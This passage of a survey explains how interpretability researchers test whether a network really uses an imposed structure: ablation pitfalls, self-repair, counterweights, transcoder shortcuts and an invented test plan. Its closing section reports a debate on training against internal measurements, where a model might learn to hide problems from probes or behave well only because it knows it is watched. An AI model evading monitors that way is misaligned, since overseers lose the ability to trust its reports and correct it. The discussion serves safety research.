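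Geiger and colleagues call a program that passes every swap a faithful interpretation of the network. Sun and Toneva consider a match necessary but not sufficient for that. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can fit one network and several circuits can fit one algorithm. A perfect match therefore supports predictions about those swaps, but it doesn't show that the designer's program is the only correct description.

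### Networks that can only run a program

If a network can only be a program, there is no need to ask whether its computation matches one. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so heavily that software can translate the trained network into Python code with exactly the same behaviour.

Each variable has its own section of the residual stream. Each attention head or MLP block reads only a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new section that nothing else can overwrite. An attention head applies a rule that pairs each query value with one key value, then copies a variable from the closest matching position. For example, a rule might be "if this token is an a, find an earlier position whose previous token was an a". An MLP block is a lookup table. Training adjusts probabilities over the possible rules, and the final model keeps the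 most likely rule in each place.

A bypass is impossible because every route from input to output appears in the code. On short inputs, the learned programs were over 99% accurate on five of seven tasks, including sorting and checking brackets. They scored 98.4% on a harder counting task and 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency. In recognizing names of people, places and organizations in news sentences, the best program had an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that always gives each word its most common label.

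The restrictions hurt performance as the inputs grew longer and the vocabularies larger. In the hardest setting, the programs scored more than 50 percentage points below standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues blame the training procedure more than the architecture, because they could often write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

The designer also gives up control over the algorithm. A person can sort a list in RASP with two layers of one head each, but the best learned program used three layers of eight heads each. A smaller learned program came to about 300 lines of Python, not counting the final classifier's weights, and relied on heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. You can step through this code in a debugger and trust that it is what the network does, but it may still be hard to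 say why it sorts correctly. In interchange intervention training, by contrast, the designer starts with an algorithm that people understand but then has to establish that the network follows it.

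## How ablation tests can mislead, and whether to train on the measurements

Most of the evidence that a network uses an imposed structure comes from ablations and swaps, which can understate or overstate a component's importance. A component can seem unimportant because other components make up for its loss, or essential because the replacement value disrupts the layers that receive it.

### When other components compensate

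In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter language model recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Using 1,209 prompts, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer should also harm the later layers that depend on it.

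When the researchers ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated for part of the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and some late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit would seem to add only 0.6. The compensation was also fairly predictable from the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variation.

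Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes an ablation with no effect hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output y = x + f, where x is normally a copy of the input u. If f is always −x, then y is always zero and x never matters. If instead f is zero while x is intact and becomes u when someone changes x, the output normally comes entirely from x, yet ablating x changes nothing. Ablation therefore would not distinguish an imposed structure with a backup like this from one that the network bypasses.

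### Removing components together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) presents a way to find such backups. Its main example is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write "Mary", and the model's logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than for "John". Removing all three heads lowers this margin only to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

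The method ablates every other head twice, once with the main heads in place and once after removing them. Each head's score is

score = (effect of removing it after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A backup scores high because it matters only after the main heads are gone. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally in both cases. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so some test of this kind is necessary.

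The method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they caused, did not reveal the backups, which then ranked higher only 40% of the time (chance is 50%). When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

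The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied example. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the user to specify the main components. This matters less for an imposed structure, because the designer already knows where it is.

### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many "backup" components were active all along, pushing against the component that the researchers removed, rather than switching on when it failed. They tested four language models on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. They moved these neurons' activations in steps between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. They describe each step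 by a dose λ, which is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value from the other statement.

A component that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, then suddenly contribute more. Instead, the contributions of most later components followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

Suppose a component's own contribution is 0.5 and its γ is −1.5. It contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2.0 after a full swap. It would seem to have compensated by 1.5 in the midpoint test and by 3.0 in the full-swap test, although it followed the same rule throughout.

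Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the response range. But the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

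*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a backup response that grows gradually. The researchers took a model with 410 million parameters and removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. As they removed more, other heads that normally suppress the word the model is about to copy suppressed it less, until almost none of the suppression was left.

Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unused. If counterweights are common, the measured compensation also depends heavily on the replacement value, so results from zero, mean and resample ablation can't be compared directly.

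### When the replacement causes the damage

Ablation overstates a component's importance when the replacement puts the network in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose a unit s is always +1 or −1, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 1, so those layers get no information about the input from s. But setting s to its mean, 0, changes the square to 0 and could ruin the output. Replacing s with its value from another input leaves the output unchanged.

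Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing, to distinguish it from the deletion of information that a test is meant to measure. To reduce it, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss with the component fixed at a

A constant contains no information about the current input, so it deletes as much as zero or mean ablation does. The best constant, a*, also never does more damage than resampling does on average, because resampling picks a constant at random, and the average damage over constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. In the example, a* is +1 or −1, and the measured damage is zero.

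Li and Janson tried this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in the name task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So about two thirds of the apparent importance under mean ablation, and almost nine tenths under zero ablation, came from the replacement value. The best constant may still disrupt later layers a little, so even the damage measured with it could overstate a component's importance.

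The data used to compute the mean or supply the resampled values also affect the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both kinds of ablation preserve whatever is constant across those data. For example, if every prompt has the same grammar, ablating a component leaves its contribution to grammar in place, which helps a researcher isolate one task.

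### When removed parts cancel out

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by removing everything else, which can make the circuit look better than it is. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the right answer's logit, while part A of the remaining network adds 3 and part B subtracts 3. The total is 2 both in the intact model and with A and B removed, so the circuit seems to be the whole explanation. But removing only A gives −1 and removing only B gives 5, so both parts affect the output and their effects cancel. A search over what to delete can favor such cancellations, which may partly explain how Drori's pruning found circuits for a task the model never learned.

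Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the test stricter by removing random amounts of each part. Their method writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For each input, a second network predicts how important each piece is, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The researchers then multiply each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where g is its predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between deleted and intact. Training pushes the output to stay the same under these random changes and pushes the importance values toward zero.

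In the example with A and B, the output becomes 2 + 3·(r_A − r_B). The average squared change is 1.5, so the random test detects parts that the all-or-nothing test missed. But it can underestimate the worst case when there are many parts. With 100 cancelling pairs of +0.3 and −0.3, random amounts typically shift the output by about 1.2, while removing every negative part and keeping every positive one shifts it by 30.

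Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to find how much of each supposedly irrelevant piece to restore to do the most damage. They explain the need for this with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has one piece for each training example, which reproduces the model's output on that example alone, and a final piece that makes them all sum to the real weights. Keeping only the right piece for each example gives perfect answers, but this is only a lookup table. The decomposition fails the stricter test because restoring some of the other pieces would disrupt the answers.

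When the method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use mattered at each token position. Keeping only the pieces with a predicted importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the adversary took 20 search steps and 40.2 when it took 320, so some combinations of pieces predicted to be unimportant could still change the output drastically.

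It isn't clear how much of this is a failure. A strong enough adversary can combine random noise from unused parts into a large effect, so testing against one would rule out even explanations that most people would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone might want to perform. For an imposed structure, those would include removing random subsets of the other routes, as well as removing all of them at once.

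### Two steps that look like one

Another way to study a network is to train a more readable replacement for part of it. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write directly to later layers. Researchers trace circuits through these features and usually assume that the original network works the same way.

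*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this assumption on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer checks whether each pair differs, using four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network therefore computes the answer in two steps.

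The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. According to the researchers' longer post on this work, it had learned a lookup table. Four first-layer features each recognized one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote that answer directly. The real network can't compute the answer if the connection between its layers is broken. Training a separate transcoder for each layer preserved both steps.

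The training loss encourages this shortcut. It penalizes active features, but having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. Under one common formula, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers receives a penalty of √4, or 2, while four separate features, one for each layer, receive a total of 4. A cross-layer transcoder is therefore an example of a network that satisfies a structure loss without following the intended computation.

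The evidence from real language models is less certain. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software license with "sell". Separate transcoders for each layer revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing those features turned "sell" into "selling". The same features were active in a made-up license, where changing them pushed the model toward words such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, which suggested that the model had memorized the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right. They propose a penalty that applies separately to each layer a feature writes to, but a commenter who had tried this on another model saw little difference in how features were distributed across layers.

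A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already presented constructed cases in which even a single-layer transcoder matches each step's output through a different mechanism from the network's. A cross-layer transcoder could therefore hide a step that the network takes, such as computing the running sum in multiplication. A designer who wants to know whether a network uses such an intermediate result should confirm the transcoder's result by intervening on the original network.

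### A test plan on an invented example

No single test avoids all these errors, but a combination can reveal most of them. Suppose a network reads the goals of a football match in order and predicts the winner. A structure loss trains a linear readout to recover the goal difference from 20 units in a middle layer. In 95% of the training matches, the winner also scored the last goal, so the network could bypass those units and pick the team that scored last.

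The designer could run these six tests:

1. Remove the 20 units by setting them to their means.
2. Remove everything else, by keeping the units and replacing the activations on all other routes with values from random matches. Repeat this with random subsets of the other routes.
3. Swap in the units' values from a match that the other team won, and count how often the answer changes to that team.
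4. Trace the answer with a method that training did not use, such as an attribution method that follows each part of a vector through the network.
5. Train a control network whose units must encode the goal difference from a random other match.
6. Test the network on shifted data, here matches in which the loser scored last.

These are invented results, in percent, for four networks that satisfy the structure loss equally well:

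| | Uses the units | Uses the units, has a backup | Bypasses the units | Bypasses the units, but removal disrupts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, intact network | 97 | 97 | 95 | 95 |
| Goal difference readable from the units | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Right answers, units removed | 50 | 92 | 95 | 58 |
| Right answers, everything else removed | 94 | 93 | 50 | 50 |
| Swaps that change the answer as expected | 94 | 90 | 2 | 3 |
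| Share of the answer traced to the units | 85 | 80 | 4 | 5 |
| Right answers when the loser scored last | 93 | 91 | 3 | 4 |

Someone who only removed the units would misjudge two of the four networks. The network with a backup would seem not to use its units, and the network in the last column would seem to depend on them. Swaps lead to the right conclusion for all four networks.

To tell a backup from a bypass, the designer can also remove the route that carries the last scorer. The network with a backup then loses 1 point if its units are intact, but 42 points (from 92% to 50%) if they have been removed. The network that bypasses its units loses 45 points either way. Gong and colleagues use this comparison.

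If the units work when everything else is removed but fail when only random subsets are removed, the removed parts were probably cancelling each other out. If about half the swaps work, the answer may depend on both routes. But swaps that merely disrupt the network would also change a two-way answer about half the time, so the designer should also try swaps between matches with the same winner, which should not change the answer.

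The control network shows whether the content of the structure loss mattered. Suppose the network trained on the true goal difference gets 93% right when the loser scored last. If the control gets 5% right in the same cases, the content probably made the difference. If the control gets 90%, the extra loss helped in some other way, as random targets did in experiments on human rationales.

A network may also pass every test on ordinary matches but fail when the loser scored last. The designer should then check the readout on those matches. If the units show the wrong winner, the later layers may be using them correctly, but the earlier layers set those units by a rule that works only on familiar data.

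The fourth test needs a method that wasn't used in training. A developer who trained on swaps can't rely on the same kind of swap for the test, because a network can match its program on nearly all the training swaps and still fail on new combinations. Training on more measurements therefore leaves fewer for this test.

### Should developers train on these measurements?

A measurement can become unreliable once training rewards a model for changing it. In 2026, AI safety researchers argued about this problem in the training of advanced AI systems. Critics of training on internal measurements therefore want to keep them out of training as an independent check. If developers train only on behavior and the model behaves well, they can still look inside for signs that it does so for the wrong reasons. If they also train on those signs and the signs disappear, they can't tell whether the problem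 is gone or just harder to detect.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agrees that this is the strongest concern but thinks research on such training is reasonable. His best argument is that some goals are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behavior, such as acting for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason why internal measurements must be worse stand-ins than behavior, so researchers have to test whether they are.

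Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a single independent check, which training on it could destroy. It includes many techniques, and training on one may leave others intact. He thinks none is yet a proven safety test, and he doesn't know of a lie detector he would trust. In his view, researchers who train against a fixed probe may still be able to train a new one that works afterwards, but retraining the probe throughout could teach the model to avoid anything a probe can read.

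The critics reply that training on behavior is different because it leaves the model's internals available to check. They also worry that AI companies will use a technique that seems to work unless someone has shown that it hides problems. Nanda answers that this is a reason to do the experiments now, and that using internals to train the most advanced models would be a separate decision.

Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq and colleagues developed much of their decomposition work, wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Thomas McGrath, who also led the work on the Hydra effect, makes the case in Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Suppose a training text contains solutions to math problems written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both math and pirate speech. Goodfire splits the weight update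 into parts with readable labels, so that a developer could keep the math and reject the pirate speech.

Goodfire reports that the obvious way to do this, deleting the pirate direction from every update, fails because the text still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. The company therefore looks for methods that don't work against gradient descent, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". Its best argument is that models always learn unintended lessons from their data, and developers currently have to guess what these are and test for them after training. In one experiment, the model was rewarded for avoiding false statements, as judged by a probe on a frozen copy of it. The probe could still detect such statements in the model after training.

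Critics reply that choosing among parts of an update is safe only if people can identify and understand all of them. Otherwise, training can move the unwanted lesson into the parts they don't understand. The results on cross-layer transcoders strengthen this objection, since a tool can reproduce a network's outputs and still leave out one of its steps.

To keep the checks independent, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Testing happens less often, so it could use ones that take more, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. The company admits that this solution is hypothetical and that tools based on the same assumptions may fail together.

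Experiments on much smaller models support parts of both positions. Training attention on human rationales had a mostly superficial effect, which researchers found by using attribution methods held out of training. An independent measurement can therefore catch a superficial fix. But when Dembinsky and colleagues trained image classifiers on gradients, the scores of related gradient methods improved too, so those methods would have been poor independent checks even though training hadn't used them.
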